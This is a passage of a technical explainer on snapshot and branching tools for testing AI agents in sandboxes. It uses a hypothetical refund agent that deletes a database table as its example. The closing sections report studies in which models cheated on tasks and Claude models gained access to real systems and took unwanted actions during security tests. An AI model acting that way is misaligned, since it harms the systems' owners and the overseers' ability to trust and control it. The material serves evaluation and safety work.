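To choose what to copy, Crab has to detect what the turn changed. Tool names don't help much, because 60% of all tool calls in the Terminal-Bench runs were to a general tool for running shell commands. A command that runs a Python script might print one line, rewrite a hundred files or start a server, and the tool call would look the same.

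Crab instead observes the effects with eBPF, a Linux feature for running small monitoring programs inside the operating system's kernel. These programs record when a process in the sandbox creates, deletes, renames or writes to a file. Crab separately checks which processes have started or exited since the last snapshot, and whether the remaining ones have written to their memory. To detect those writes, it uses a Linux feature that marks each page of memory a process changes, and it clears the marks after every snapshot.

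Based on the net change over a turn, Crab saves the files, the processes, both, or neither. Almost every shell command starts a short-lived process, and many create temporary files, but if the process has exited and the files are gone by the end of the turn, there is nothing to save. Crab uses ZFS, a file system with built-in snapshots, to save files and CRIU to save processes.

With Claude Code, Crab saved nothing after 87% of turns, only files after 5%, and both files and processes after 8%. Those few turns matter so much because an agent that starts a process at turn 10, such as a server, may need it at every turn until the end.

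Skipping a necessary snapshot would be a serious error, so Wu and colleagues checked Crab's decisions against 2,063 turns they had labelled by hand. Crab missed no changes to files or processes. It wrongly reported a file change in 2.3% of the turns without one, which leads only to an unnecessary file snapshot.

Saving the parts separately means that Crab has to pair them up again. Suppose it saves both after turn 0, only the files after turn 1, nothing after turn 2, only the processes after turn 3, and only the files after turn 4. With P for processes and F for files, the restore points are:

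- after turn 0: (P0, F0)
- after turns 1 and 2: (P0, F1)
- after turn 3: (P3, F1)
- after turn 4: (P3, F4)

The pair (P0, F1) is consistent, unlike the old server and the new disk. Crab detected no lasting change to the processes during turn 1, so P0 still describes them correctly. Crab publishes a pair only when both parts are complete, and it keeps the earlier pairs so a tester can go back to any of them.

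The exception to this rule is agents that run inside the sandbox, as Claude Code does in these experiments. Such an agent's own memory changes on nearly every turn, so tracking it would force Crab to make a process dump each time. Crab ignores those changes, so a restore can bring back an agent whose memory is from an earlier point than the files around it.

Wu and colleagues illustrate the problem with a file called foo. An early turn writes "a" to the file, and turn 3 appends "b", so it contains "ab". Crab saves the files after turn 3, but its latest process dump is from turn 2. After a crash, it restores the processes from turn 2 and the files from turn 3 (P2, F3). The file correctly contains "ab", but the agent's memory ends at turn 2. The agent queries the model for the next step, the model outputs a command to append "b", and the file becomes "abb".

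Crab prevents this by keeping every earlier request and reply. When the restored agent repeats an old request, the proxy recognises it and returns a synthetic reply based on the stored history, without contacting the model. The proxy does this until the agent has caught up with the files, and the agent runs none of the old commands in the meantime. An exact copy of the stored reply would not work, because it contains the command to append "b".

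### When saving the files is enough

AgentRewind lets an agent abandon a failed approach, return to an earlier point and try again with a note about what went wrong. It restores the workspace folder and everything below it, but does not cover running processes, network requests or external services.

After each model call and tool call, AgentRewind commits the workspace to a separate git repository outside the workspace. To go back, it deletes files that didn't exist at the chosen point, reverses later edits and restores files deleted since then.

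The appendix to *AgentRewind* lists some gaps inside the workspace as well. Git does not record empty directories or most file permissions, so AgentRewind can't restore them. It doesn't change files containing passwords and other secrets, and it deletes caches and build folders. If the top folder of the workspace is itself a git repository, the agent's commits stay in its history even though the files are restored.

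Within AgentRewind's boundary, restoring the files made a large difference. On 82 long engineering tasks, GPT-5.4 solved 62.2% without rewinding and 87.8% with AgentRewind. When AgentRewind restored the conversation but not the files, GPT-5.4 solved 43.9%, fewer than without rewinding.

AgentRewind also improved results on Terminal-Bench 2.0, from 78.7% to 83.1%, a gain of four tasks out of 89. This is consistent with Wu and colleagues' poor results for file-only recovery, because AgentRewind's agent was live and could restart a server or take another route, and the score measured finished tasks rather than faithful restores. A tester who wants a fair branch would also have to turn off the note from the failed attempt, because the original agent didn't have it at turn 40.

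*TenonAgent* (2026), which describes a system for shutting down idle sandboxes and rebuilding them later, gives conditions under which files are enough:

- The harness keeps the conversation and task progress outside the sandbox.
- Every command runs as a new process, and no later command needs a background program, open connection, shell session or interpreter left by an earlier one.
- All changes that later commands need are in folders that the snapshot covers.
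- The last command and every process it started have ended, and the harness has recorded the result.

If an agent breaks these conditions, for example by starting a server it will need later, TenonAgent leaves the sandbox running. The refund agent breaks them because its database server has to stay on. The shop could change the harness to shut the server down cleanly after every turn and restart it before the next. A file snapshot would then be enough for the database, as long as it included the database's folder and nothing else relied on the server's memory.

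### Testing a restore

A tester should check the restored sandbox before trusting any branches from it. One way is to run the task's own tests. Li and colleagues did this for the unfinished work in their benchmark, confirming that each rebuilt state was still usable and still failed the original tests. Failing those tests is weak evidence on its own, since a badly damaged state would fail them too. The training system in *Where to Learn and How Far to Roll Out* goes further by running health checks on the restored programs and comparing the task's grade before and after the restore.

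An experiment by Pakhomov and Nijkamp shows how a restore can pass several reasonable checks and still be wrong. They saved 24 states of a simulated environment in which tool calls fail at random, and used a fixed program instead of a model to choose the actions. Each restored copy had the same fingerprint as the saved state, and for all 24 states, five copies behaved identically to one another. But the copies behaved differently from the original run in 9 of the 24 cases when tool calls failed 5% of the time, and in 20 cases when tool calls failed 20% of the time.

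The snapshot had left out the environment's position in its sequence of random numbers. All five copies started from the same wrong position, so they agreed with one another. The fingerprint did not reveal the error because it covered only what was in the snapshot. The final grades did not reveal it either, because the program retried each failed call until it worked and so got the same grade every time. Once Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved the position too, every copy matched the original run.

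The restored sandbox therefore has to be compared with the original run, and not just with other copies. For the refund agent, the log already contains what is needed:

1. At the end of turn 40, record fingerprints of the files, the running processes, the open network ports, and the shell's current folder and settings. Ask the database server a few harmless questions, such as how many rows the table has.
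2. Restore the snapshot in a separate sandbox and repeat these checks. The question has to go to the running server, because AppWorld's files were correct while the program was using something else.
3. Run the recorded commands from turn 41 onwards without a model, and compare each result with the log. Use recorded responses for calls to the payment company. Ignore differences that are bound to occur, such as process numbers and running times.
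4. Restore a second copy after the first has deleted the table, and check that the table is still there. If it isn't, the branches are sharing files.
5. Damage another copy on purpose, for example by removing one row or stopping the server, and make sure that the checks detect it.

An exact repetition needs every result to match. For branches with fresh samples, Pakhomov and Nijkamp require only that restored and uninterrupted runs produce the same outcomes at similar rates, within a margin chosen before the test. Testing snapshots from several turns is also useful, because a restore that works at turn 40 may fail at turn 25 if the agent had a different program running then.

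## Making snapshots fast enough to take at every turn

Since nobody knows which turn will go wrong, the harness has to save the sandbox often. If it saves only every 15 turns, the last snapshot before the refund agent deletes the table is from turn 30. The tester must then either re-execute the commands from turns 31 to 40 or let the model choose again, which produces a different prefix.

The time each snapshot takes also limits how many runs the harness can save in this way. At the failure rates assumed earlier, a tester needs 149 full runs for a 95% chance of finding a risky state. At 60 turns per run, that makes 8,940 snapshots. They would take over 12 hours at five seconds each, but about a minute and a half at ten milliseconds each.

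### Six existing mechanisms

In October 2025, Xu and colleagues at Columbia University timed six methods of saving and restoring a sandbox. They varied how much memory or how many files a program had modified, and timed one save plus one restore on a 56-core server with 128 GB of memory. Times are in seconds, and a dash means the method does not save that kind of state or they gave no figure.

| Modified state | CRIU | Docker commit | Podman commit | CRIU + OverlayFS prototype | Podman with CRIU | AWS virtual machine |
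|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.060 | 0.416 | 0.835 | 0.418 | 1.657 | 353 |
| 1 GB of memory | 0.760 | – | – | 1.079 | 9.921 | – |
| 2 GB of memory | 1.445 | – | – | 1.757 | 18.154 | – |
| 1 GB of files | – | 5.097 | 7.935 | 2.499 | 14.735 | – |
| 2 GB of files | – | 6.915 | 12.914 | 4.622 | 26.648 | – |

Xu and colleagues' prototype combines CRIU with OverlayFS, a Linux file system that stacks layers of files. It saves both processes and files, and with 2 GB of memory it took about 0.3 seconds longer than CRIU alone. Podman, a program for running containers, has a built-in combination with CRIU that also saves both, but it took ten times as long as the prototype.

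With the cloud virtual machine, starting 149 branches one after another could take up to 14.6 hours, even with nothing modified. (The true figure would be somewhat lower, because the tester saves only once and the 353 seconds include a save.)

A save that takes a second or two may not delay the agent if the harness runs it while waiting for the model's reply. Wu and colleagues measured median waits of 1.8 to 3.7 seconds per turn for three agents. But sandboxes on the same machine share its disks, which can slow saves down when many run at once, and 64 simultaneous CRIU dumps of 1 GB each took 47 seconds.

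Wu and colleagues also tried saving everything after every turn while Claude Code worked on Terminal-Bench, with one crash and recovery in each task. With 16 sandboxes on the machine, the median task took 107 seconds, the same as without snapshots or crashes. With 96 sandboxes, it took 476 seconds, compared with 126 without them. Almost all of the extra time came from process memory, since ZFS file snapshots took at most 22 milliseconds even under heavy load. Crab saves time by skipping turns that change nothing, but it still has to dump any process that has changed.

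### Sharing what has not changed

*DeltaBox*, by researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Huawei, describes a sandbox that makes each save and restore much faster. They first measured how much a coding agent changes in one step, which averaged 12.2% of the process memory and about 0.005% of the files. For a sandbox with 1 GB of memory in use and 3.5 GB of files, that is 122 MB of memory and less than 0.2 MB of files.

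DeltaBox uses copy-on-write to avoid duplicating data that hasn't changed. Two processes can share the same page of memory, usually 4 KB, while both only read it. The operating system marks the page as read-only and makes a private copy for whichever process tries to write to it. The second process is therefore quick to create and needs extra memory only for pages that later differ.

To snapshot files, DeltaBox extends OverlayFS. An OverlayFS folder has one writable layer on top of several read-only layers. When a program reads a file, the system searches the layers from the top down. When a program edits a file from a lower layer, the system first copies it to the top layer. To save the files after turn 40, DeltaBox makes the current top layer read-only and puts an empty writable layer above it. If the agent deletes the table's files at turn 41, only the new layer records the deletion. To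 return to turn 40, DeltaBox discards that layer and adds an empty one.

Standard OverlayFS can't switch layers in a running sandbox, because it fixes the list of layers when the folder is mounted. Remounting the folder would require restarting the agent's process, which took 0.4 to 17 seconds in the DeltaBox tests. DeltaBox's modified version switches layers in place in about 0.2 milliseconds. A program may still have a file open from before the switch, so DeltaBox numbers each switch. When the program next uses the file, the system compares numbers and, if they differ, looks the file up again in the current layers.

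Editing one line of a large file would still copy the whole file to the top layer. DeltaBox avoids this by storing the layers on XFS, a file system that lets two versions of a file share their unchanged blocks.

The layers also slow down some reads. *TClone* (Huang, Asch and colleagues, 2026) reports that in standard OverlayFS, reading a 1 MB file that was in the bottom layer and not yet in memory took about 1.3 milliseconds with no extra layers and 5.7 milliseconds with 50. DeltaBox adds a layer only when files have changed, and its test runs never needed more than 15.

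### Forking a frozen process

For memory, DeltaBox relies on fork, the standard Linux operation for creating a copy of a process. Fork copies the process's page tables, which record where each page is, but shares the pages themselves through copy-on-write. DeltaBox saves the worker, the process inside the sandbox that carries out the agent's actions, in these steps:

1. The worker finishes its action and waits for the next command, with no file half-written.
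2. The worker forks. The copy freezes immediately and becomes the template for this turn.
3. While the worker is still idle, DeltaBox freezes the top file layer and adds a new one.
4. DeltaBox registers the template and the layers as one restore point. If anything fails before this, the restore point never becomes available.
5. CRIU writes the frozen template to disk in the background, and the original worker can carry on.

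To return to turn 40, DeltaBox kills the current worker, switches the file layers back and forks a new worker from turn 40's template. The layer switch and the fork can happen at the same time, but the new worker gets no command until both finish, so it never runs with the memory of one turn and the files of another.

The template stays frozen, so DeltaBox can fork it again for the next branch. DeltaBox can also create many branches in one operation, each with its own writable file layer. With up to 64 branches, this took between 0.55 and 5.1 milliseconds per branch.

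If DeltaBox has removed a template to save memory, it restores the worker from the CRIU copy on disk. It starts the process before loading all its memory and fetches each page when the process first accesses it. The restore takes 9.29 milliseconds on average, although the process may run more slowly at first while it waits for pages.

Network connections need separate treatment. Python libraries for calling language models often keep connections and background threads open, and fork copies only the thread that called it. The new process could end up with a half-open connection, or with a lock whose owner no longer exists. DeltaBox moves the connections to the model into a separate process that it neither saves nor restores. (It also undoes nothing on remote services.)

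### Measured speed and where it matters

The DeltaBox tests replayed recorded runs in which an agent searched for fixes to bugs in SWE-bench Verified, a checked subset of SWE-bench. The agent repeatedly returned to earlier states and tried something else, averaging 26.4 saves and 27.8 restores per run. DeltaBox ran in a virtual machine with four virtual processors and 8 GB of memory, on a server with 96 processor cores and a fast solid-state disk.

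| Method | Average save | Average restore |
|---|---|---|
| DeltaBox | 10.83 ms | 1.86 ms |
| CRIU with copied files | 568 ms | 610 ms |
| CubeSandbox | 840 ms | 644 ms |
| E2B | 1,072 ms | 425 ms |
| Copied files with re-execution | 313 ms | 14,221 ms |

CubeSandbox, sandbox software from the Chinese company Tencent, saves a whole virtual machine, as E2B does. Both copied only the memory that had changed. The last method copies the original files once per run. To restore, it restarts the agent and reruns the earlier commands, and these two steps took 96% of the 14.2-second restore time.

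DeltaBox did its 10.83 milliseconds of work while the model was generating a reply, so the agent never waited for it. In a separate test on 12 search runs, saving and restoring took 39–51% of the total time with E2B and CubeSandbox, and 1–2% with DeltaBox.

The companies' own figures are hard to compare with those from the DeltaBox tests. According to E2B's documentation, pausing a sandbox takes about four seconds per gigabyte of memory. Tencent Cloud claims "hundred-millisecond" snapshots and rollbacks in *TencentCloud/CubeSandbox v0.3.0* (2026), the release notes for the version tested. The DeltaBox tests timed the whole interval until the agent responded again, and waiting for that response took up more than half of each restore for E2B and CubeSandbox. DeltaBox is also faster partly because it saves less, copying a process and its files inside a virtual machine that keeps running.

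A search that goes back after almost every step benefits from this speed far more than the refund test does. Wu and colleagues' median times for Claude Code imply about 3.5 seconds per turn, or about 70 seconds for a 20-turn branch. An E2B restore would add 0.6% to that time, so using DeltaBox instead would save less than half a second per branch. Re-execution would add about 20%. A tester who restores once per branch can accept a one-second restore but still needs fast saves, because the harness saves at every turn of every run.

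### What DeltaBox gives up

Each template keeps the old version of every page that has changed since the template was saved. With no limit on the number of templates, memory use grew to 4.7 times its original size within 28 saves. Each save added about 13% of the original size, close to the 12.2% of memory that changes in an average step. This growth would continue until the virtual machine ran out of memory.

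DeltaBox has three ways to limit this growth:

- It can keep only the most recently used templates and restore the others from disk. This costs a few milliseconds per restore.
- It can skip the snapshot after commands that only read, such as searching for text. These made up 77% of the save points in one test. To restore such a turn, DeltaBox goes back to the last full snapshot and runs the reading commands again.
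- It can delete states that the search will never revisit. This is little use to a tester, who may want to go back to any turn once the failure is known.

The fast restore also requires a worker with a single thread and no live child processes. The refund agent runs a database server, which normally uses several threads or processes. If the server runs under the worker, DeltaBox cannot use a template and relies on CRIU to save the worker and all the processes under it. The tests include no restore time for this case. The 9.29 milliseconds is for single-threaded workers whose templates DeltaBox had removed.

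DeltaBox runs all branches of a task in the same virtual machine, so they share its operating system kernel and every file outside the folder that holds the task's code. If the refund database stores its data elsewhere on the disk, as database servers usually do, deleting the table in one branch deletes it in all of them. Later branches would start without the table, and the tester's count of deletions would be wrong. The shop would have to move the data into the task's folder before using DeltaBox for this test. Services such as E2B avoid the problem by giving each branch its own virtual machine, which also prevents a kernel crash in one branch from stopping the others.

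### Incremental dumps with standard tools

Planarian dumps every process in the container, so the refund agent's database server needs no special handling. Guo and colleagues built Planarian on CRIU and ZFS, and it works with unmodified versions of CRIU and the Linux kernel.

CRIU can already make incremental dumps, which contain only the pages that have changed since the previous dump. It finds these pages from the same Linux marks that Crab uses. After a restore, CRIU has to make a full dump again because the restored process has newly created memory, and Linux marks every page of it as changed. CRIU also makes a full dump if the process started after the previous dump, since it might be an unrelated program with the same process number. Combining that program's changed pages with the old dump would give it another program's memory.

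Because the restored process is a continuation of the saved one, Planarian clears the marks just before the process resumes. It then changes the recorded time of the previous dump to just after the restored process started, so that CRIU accepts the process but still rejects any that start later. When Planarian creates a branch, it makes this change in a separate copy of the dump, because other branches may be using the original.

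This also helps a tester who wants to save the branches. Suppose the tester starts 149 branches from turn 40, each with 1 GB of memory in use. If every branch began with a full dump, the first round of snapshots would take up 149 GB. If each turn changes 12.2% of the memory, incremental dumps would take up about 18 GB.

Guo and colleagues tested Planarian on a 24-core server with 128 GB of memory. They replayed recorded agent runs, including the waits for the model, and compared Planarian with Podman's full snapshots. On nine system administration tasks, saving after every tool call and rolling back once at the end added 1% to the running time with Planarian and 20% with full snapshots. On 16 software configuration tasks, it added under 3% with Planarian and 59% with full snapshots.

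With 8 GB of changed memory, Planarian saved a snapshot 74 times as fast as Podman but restored it only 4 times as fast. Planarian still has to rebuild the process from the dump, which DeltaBox avoids by keeping a frozen copy in memory. Planarian therefore suits a test that saves at every turn and restores occasionally. In a tree search, Podman's snapshots had ten times the overhead of Planarian's, but the whole search took only 9% longer with Podman because most of the extra work happened while the model was generating replies.

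### Forking everything in the container

TClone extends fork from one process to a whole group, for agents that use a desktop with windows and a browser. It briefly freezes the desktop, records how the processes are related, and rebuilds them in a new container that shares most of its memory with the original through copy-on-write. The branch can start at once, while a background program writes a lasting copy to disk. In tests by Huang and colleagues, TClone created 16 simultaneous copies in about 10 seconds, while CRIU took more than 50 seconds. Each copy has its own network, so two copies of a server can use the same port number. However, TClone needs a modified Linux kernel, which many testers can't install on shared machines.

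TimeTravelContainer runs without a modified kernel or administrator rights. Guo and colleagues at NVIDIA (a different group from Planarian's) built it on gVisor, an ordinary program that imitates the Linux kernel for the processes inside it. Because gVisor keeps its records of processes, open files and connections in its own memory, TimeTravelContainer can copy them when it creates a branch. The branch and the original share the processes' memory and files through copy-on-write.

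TimeTravelContainer was tested on a chip design program that takes a long time to load. Saving the design, starting a second copy of the program and loading the file took 86.5 seconds, while a fork took 1.03 seconds. This compares the fork with the program's own save function, so it doesn't show how much faster TimeTravelContainer is than CRIU.

Six copies loaded from saved files needed 25.1 GB of memory, while six forks needed 7.5 GB. After each had done some work, the loaded copies used 27.9 GB and the forks used 12.2 GB. On a larger design, forking saved 72% of the memory at the start but only 34% after the work, because the forks changed more of the memory they had shared.

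TimeTravelContainer can pause a branch and write its unshared pages to disk. A tester could fork the refund sandbox after each turn and keep the forks paused, with the database server still in memory. But Guo and colleagues did not test TimeTravelContainer with a live agent or a database.

### Forty snapshots of the refund sandbox

The time and storage needed to save the refund sandbox at the end of every turn up to turn 40 depend partly on how much state it holds. *AgentCgroup* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured coding agents on 144 tasks. The container images averaged 3.5 GB, and the agent program used about 185 MB of memory when no tool was running. Memory use peaked at 2–4 GB on some tasks, but these bursts usually lasted only a second or two during a tool call, so a snapshot between turns avoids most of them. Repeated test runs, however, sometimes left up to 502 MB in use.

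Suppose the database server and the refund service bring the total memory between turns to 1 GB, and each turn changes 12.2% of the memory and 0.005% of the files, as in the DeltaBox measurements. Snapshots could be taken in two ways, both using file layers. Xu and colleagues' prototype dumps all the memory at every turn. The other option is a full dump at turn 1 and incremental CRIU dumps after that.

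| | Full dump every turn | Incremental dumps |
|---|---|---|
| Memory on disk | 40 × 1 GB = 40 GB | 1 GB + 39 × 0.122 GB = 5.8 GB |
| File changes on disk | 7 MB | 7 MB |
| Time to save | Up to 40 × 1.08 s = 43 s | About 40 × 0.35 s = 14 s |

Both options also need one copy of the original 3.5 GB image. Copying the whole disk along with the memory at every turn would take 180 GB. The 43 seconds includes a restore for each save, so the saves alone would take less time. The 0.35 seconds is the average for an incremental CRIU dump in the DeltaBox tests, and the processes in those tests may have been larger or smaller than the refund agent's.

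On a quiet machine, both full and incremental dumps would fit into the time the agent spends waiting for the model, which is about two minutes over 40 turns at Claude Code's median. The difference in storage is harder to avoid. For 149 runs of 60 turns, full dumps would take about 8.9 TB and incremental dumps about 1.2 TB.

The result depends heavily on how much memory each turn changes. A database that reads different tables into memory at every turn may change far more than a coding agent does. If half the memory changed each turn, the 40 incremental dumps would need 20.5 GB instead of 5.8 GB.

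Incremental dumps also depend on one another. The tester can't delete the dump from turn 20 and still restore turn 40, because the later dump may leave out pages that the earlier one contains. Long chains of dumps also take longer to restore. Planarian limits chain length by making a full dump at regular intervals. With a full dump every ten turns, the refund snapshots would take up 8.4 GB, and the tester could delete the first 30 without losing turn 40.

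If the shop shuts down the database after every turn and the worker has only one thread, DeltaBox could use its templates. Forty saves would take about 0.4 seconds of work in total. A worker that uses 185 MB would need about 1.2 GB of memory by turn 40 if DeltaBox kept every template and memory continued to grow at the measured rate.

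## Handling live services that a snapshot cannot reach

A snapshot from the end of turn 40 restores the refund agent's files and its database server, but not the payment company's records. Xu and colleagues consider the snapshot methods they timed sufficient only for isolated test environments, because deployed agents depend on databases, browsers and cloud services "whose state lives beyond the local filesystem or RAM".

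*DeltaBox* has the same limit and distinguishes outside calls by whether the agent can safely repeat them. After a restore, the agent can resend a request to a language model or download a package again. A write to a remote database needs cooperation from outside the sandbox, such as a transaction in the service, a delay before the write goes out, or a later action that reverses it.

### Broken connections and repeated actions

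Both ends of a TCP connection count the bytes they exchange. Restoring a sandbox to turn 40 resets its count to that turn, while the payment server's count stays at turn 60. The server then discards the sandbox's next request as data it already has, or returns an error if it has closed the connection. Login sessions can also fail, because the server will reject the session saved in the snapshot if the agent logged out at turn 55.

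These failures are easy to notice. To keep the error messages out of the agent's context, the harness should reconnect and log in again before it queries the model. (Tokens that expire with time are a clock problem.)

Repeated actions are harder to notice because they succeed. Many payment services require a unique reference with each request and ignore a second request with the same reference. This protects an ordinary program, which resends the same reference after a crash. A language model, however, writes the request again and may make up a new reference. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang et al., 2026) tested this with a simulated bank and Claude Code running on the open model Qwen3-32B. The bank made the transfer twice in all ten trials with a restore and in none of the ten trials without one.

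A restore can also bring back an approval that the agent has already used. Suppose a manager approves one refund at turn 38 and the agent uses the approval at turn 45. If the tester restores the run to turn 40, the approval looks unused. In tests by Zheng and colleagues, a service that checked only the approval's signature accepted it again both times, while one that kept a list of used approvals rejected it. Accepting it puts an extra refund on the payment system, and rejecting it makes the branch fail for a reason that didn't exist at turn 40. To avoid both problems, each branch needs its own login and its own approval.

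### Running a copy of the service

The most faithful remedy is to run the service inside the sandbox, so that restoring a snapshot restores the service too. Two well-known benchmarks do something similar. WebArena, which tests agents on websites, packages each site as a container with a script that resets it. OSWorld, which tests agents on desktop computers, starts each task from a virtual machine image.

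Xu and colleagues describe both benchmarks as resetting to the beginning of a task. To return to turn 40, the tester has to save the copied service mid-run, along with the rest of the sandbox. WebArena's container commits are not enough because they leave out memory.

The main drawback is the work of building the copy and keeping it up to date. The shop can copy its own database, but it doesn't have the payment company's software or data. A poor copy may lack a page or setting that the agent tries to use, which causes an error. An outdated copy is worse because everything appears to work, and the tester discovers the problem only when the agent behaves differently with the real service.

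### Branches made by the service itself

Some services can keep several versions of their data. Amazon's S3 file storage can keep old versions of a file, and databases such as Neon and Dolt can create a branch that shares unchanged data with the original. Each branch of the agent run then gets its own branch of the database.

Xu and colleagues criticise Neon for taking seconds to create each branch, which is too slow for an agent that backtracks constantly. The delay matters less for the refund test, where a 20-turn continuation takes about 70 seconds anyway. The larger problem is that the database branch has to start from turn 40, so the harness would have to create a branch after every turn, or at least after every turn that changed the database.

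Current database products may not be able to handle 149 branches from one saved point. *BranchBench* (2026) measures databases on a repeated loop in which an agent creates a branch, changes some data and evaluates the result. *Agentic Data Environments* (2026) reports that Neon, Xata, Tiger, Dolt and PostgreSQL all failed to complete the benchmark, even at a modest size. The benchmark simulates searches with hundreds or thousands of short-lived branches, so 149 branches from one saved point may still work, but the failures are a reason to test that number before relying on it.

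*BranchBench* also leaves out other users. If the shop's staff add orders while the agent works, someone has to decide who sees which changes. Xu and colleagues describe two options. The service can hide a branch's changes until somebody decides to keep them, but merging them may then cause conflicts. Or it can let agents build on one another's unfinished work, which multiplies the number of possible states. A tester who plans to discard every branch can hide all the changes and never merge them.

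### Holding actions back

A message that has left the sandbox can't be recalled, so another remedy is to delay sending it until the branch is certain to be kept. *Cordon* (2026) does this for agents in ordinary use. It makes reversible changes in a separate copy of the data and holds external actions, such as emails, in an outbox. At the end of the task it checks the whole sequence of actions, then either commits the changes and releases the outbox or discards both. In a test, the harness would delete the outbox when the branch ends.

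Holding back an outgoing action works for an email that needs no answer. A refund is more difficult because the agent may need the confirmation number for its next step. The harness then has to let the refund through, stop the branch or make up a number. If it makes one up, the agent may look for the refund in the payment system, fail to find it and issue another.

The outbox must also have been in use during the original run because, as Guo and colleagues point out, this kind of system can't undo effects it has already released. If the original agent sent a refund at turn 45, the payment company has already received it, whatever the harness does in later branches.

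### Reversing changes with Planarian

When an action has already reached the service, a second action can sometimes reverse it. Few agent systems offer this or any other kind of rollback. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found a rollback mechanism in 27 of 435 works.

Planarian, which saves the sandbox with CRIU and ZFS, also reverses changes to a remote database. It places a proxy between the harness and the database's tool server, which uses the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. For each change the agent requests, the proxy runs three statements as a single transaction:

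1. It copies the rows that the agent's command is about to change or delete.
2. It runs the agent's command.
3. It records the keys of the affected rows, so that it can later find any that the command added.

The proxy then logs a reversing action. Each sandbox snapshot includes the current position in the sequence of calls. To go back to turn 40, Planarian stops the container, reverses every later change from newest to oldest, and then restores the sandbox.

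Guo and colleagues tested Planarian by replaying recorded requests from 50 tasks on a PostgreSQL database. It took a snapshot after each request and rolled back both the sandbox and the database. This made the tasks take 3% longer. Each database request took 1.3 times as long, but the extra statements accounted for less than 0.3% of the total time.

There are three things Planarian refuses or cannot promise to do:

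- It rejects any request that it doesn't know how to reverse, before the request reaches the service. The working prototype covers only SQL databases.
- It doesn't let a second branch use the proxy if the service supports only reversing actions. Two branches would otherwise change the same database, and reversing one could damage the other. Parallel branches need a database that can branch.
- It guarantees consistency only if nobody else can change the data that the agent reads and writes. If a member of staff edits a row after the agent does, restoring the old row would erase the staff member's edit.

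The first restriction could affect the refund test. Deleting a whole table removes its column definitions, indexes and permissions along with its rows. A proxy that saves only rows can't restore the rest, so it should reject the command. The tester could still count the attempt as a deletion, but the agent's behavior after the refusal wouldn't show what it would have done if the command had succeeded.

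Reversing an action may also leave traces. After an order is deleted, a database that numbers orders automatically may still continue from the higher number. An email to a customer cannot be reversed, though a second email can apologise for it.

Planarian also leaves the agent's context in place and, like AgentRewind, adds a note about earlier attempts. A tester therefore has to replace that context with the one from turn 40.

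### Keeping account of what cannot be undone

*Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes a system that records calls to outside services but does not try to reverse their effects when it restores a checkpoint. Before each call, the system stores the agent's intention and reserves the necessary permission. It then checks the permission again, makes the call, and records the outcome as committed, failed or unknown.

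If Agent libOS crashes after sending a refund, for example, but before receiving the reply, the outcome is unknown and the system does not send the refund again. It doesn't treat a timeout or a missing reply as evidence that nothing happened. If the developer has set up a way to check, the system may look for a receipt from the service. Otherwise, the outcome stays unknown. The record can also note whether an effect is reversible, but Zhang treats this only as information. Reversing the effect would be a new action that needs its own permission.

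A record of outside writes won't take the payment system back to turn 40, but the tester could use it to see what has changed there since. If the record shows no outside writes after turn 40, restoring the sandbox may be enough. If it shows one refund, the tester knows what to correct. If it shows a write with an unknown outcome, the tester has to ask the payment company.

When Agent libOS creates a branch from a checkpoint, it drops permissions that have expired, have been revoked or allow only a limited number of uses. It also drops actions that the model had requested but the system had not yet run. This is sensible for security, but the branch may then lack a permission that the original agent had at turn 40.

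*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) compares several recent recovery systems and finds that none removes the need to sort out effects that have already reached an outside service.

### Recorded replies

A branch that uses recorded replies never contacts the service. This works best for calls that only read data, such as a search or a currency rate lookup. It works even when the service's answers vary. *Firefly* gives the examples of weather and stock prices, which change between calls, and fortune-telling tools, whose replies are random.

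Recorded replies are less reliable for writes. If a branch sends a new refund, for example, a recorded list of refunds won't include it. For actions that can't be undone, Zheng and colleagues propose using a language model to compare each new call with those already made. If the purpose is the same and only details such as the reference differ, the agent gets the recorded reply and the call isn't sent to the service. If the recipient or amount is different, the system blocks the call until someone explicitly starts a new branch. They have not yet built this, and they note that the model could make mistakes.

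### A language model in place of the service

Having a language model write the service's replies is the least faithful remedy, but it works when the tester has no copy of the service, no way to branch it and no recorded reply that matches the request. Williams and colleagues give another reason to use it, which is that testing an unreleased model on live systems could cause the real damage that the test is supposed to predict.

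A general-purpose model given only a live service's documentation imitates the service badly. *StableToolBench-MirrorAPI* (2025) ran GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini as agents on the same tasks with real services, with services imitated by GPT-4o, and with services imitated by a model trained to do so. The agents scored about as well with the trained imitator as with the real services, but significantly lower with GPT-4o, so a bad simulator can make an agent look less capable than it is.

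Simulated tools can return unrealistic error messages, which matters because an agent often chooses its next step from an error message. *MCP-Persona* (2026) compared 14 simulated tools from the office application Lark with the real ones, using 25 successful and 25 failed interactions. A simulator that had only the documentation returned generic errors instead of Lark's own codes. Simulated tools written as code, based on exploration of how the real ones behave, scored about three times as high on two measures of text similarity.

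Simulated replies can also make grading less accurate. In *Gecko* (2026), a language model judged whether agents had completed their tasks. It recognised 96.7% of successes when the tools were real and 91.3% when they were simulated. It recognised 87.5% of failures in both cases.

The most realistic results come from simulators with access to real material. Williams and colleagues worked with about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. They gave the simulator the original session, a container where it could run commands on the code as it was at the time, a database of past tool calls and replies, and read-only access to network services. They then showed another model a real and a simulated continuation and asked it to pick the real one. It mistook the simulated one for the real one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these aids and 49.5% when it had all four, close to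 the 50% expected from guessing.

This is strong evidence that the simulated replies look real, though the judge and the simulator were both based on GPT-5.4. Individual replies could still be wrong, since an invented count of old rows in the refund table would look normal.

### Whether agents behave differently

The test depends on whether the agent acts as it would with the real service. Williams and colleagues checked this by having GPT-5.4 continue its own earlier coding sessions with simulated tools. The rates of several kinds of misbehaviour were similar to those in the real sessions. This is the most useful evidence for branching, because only the tools changed while the model and the earlier part of each session stayed the same.

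Making a simulation more realistic doesn't always change how the tested model behaves. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) gave the auditing tool Petri real instructions, tool descriptions and code. Its simulated sessions then passed for real ones 32.8% of the time, up from 4.6%, but the tested models cheated on their tasks about as often as before.

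Anthropic used simulated tool replies to study incidents in which Claude models had gained access to real systems during security tests. Researchers branched from points in the original transcripts and edited what the model saw. At one branch point, stronger signs that the environment was real raised the share of branches in which Claude Mythos 5 said it was real from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it took the unwanted action stayed at about 45%. The model changed course only after an unambiguous statement that the system was real. Anthropic warns that the edits and simulated replies may have made the model behave unusually.

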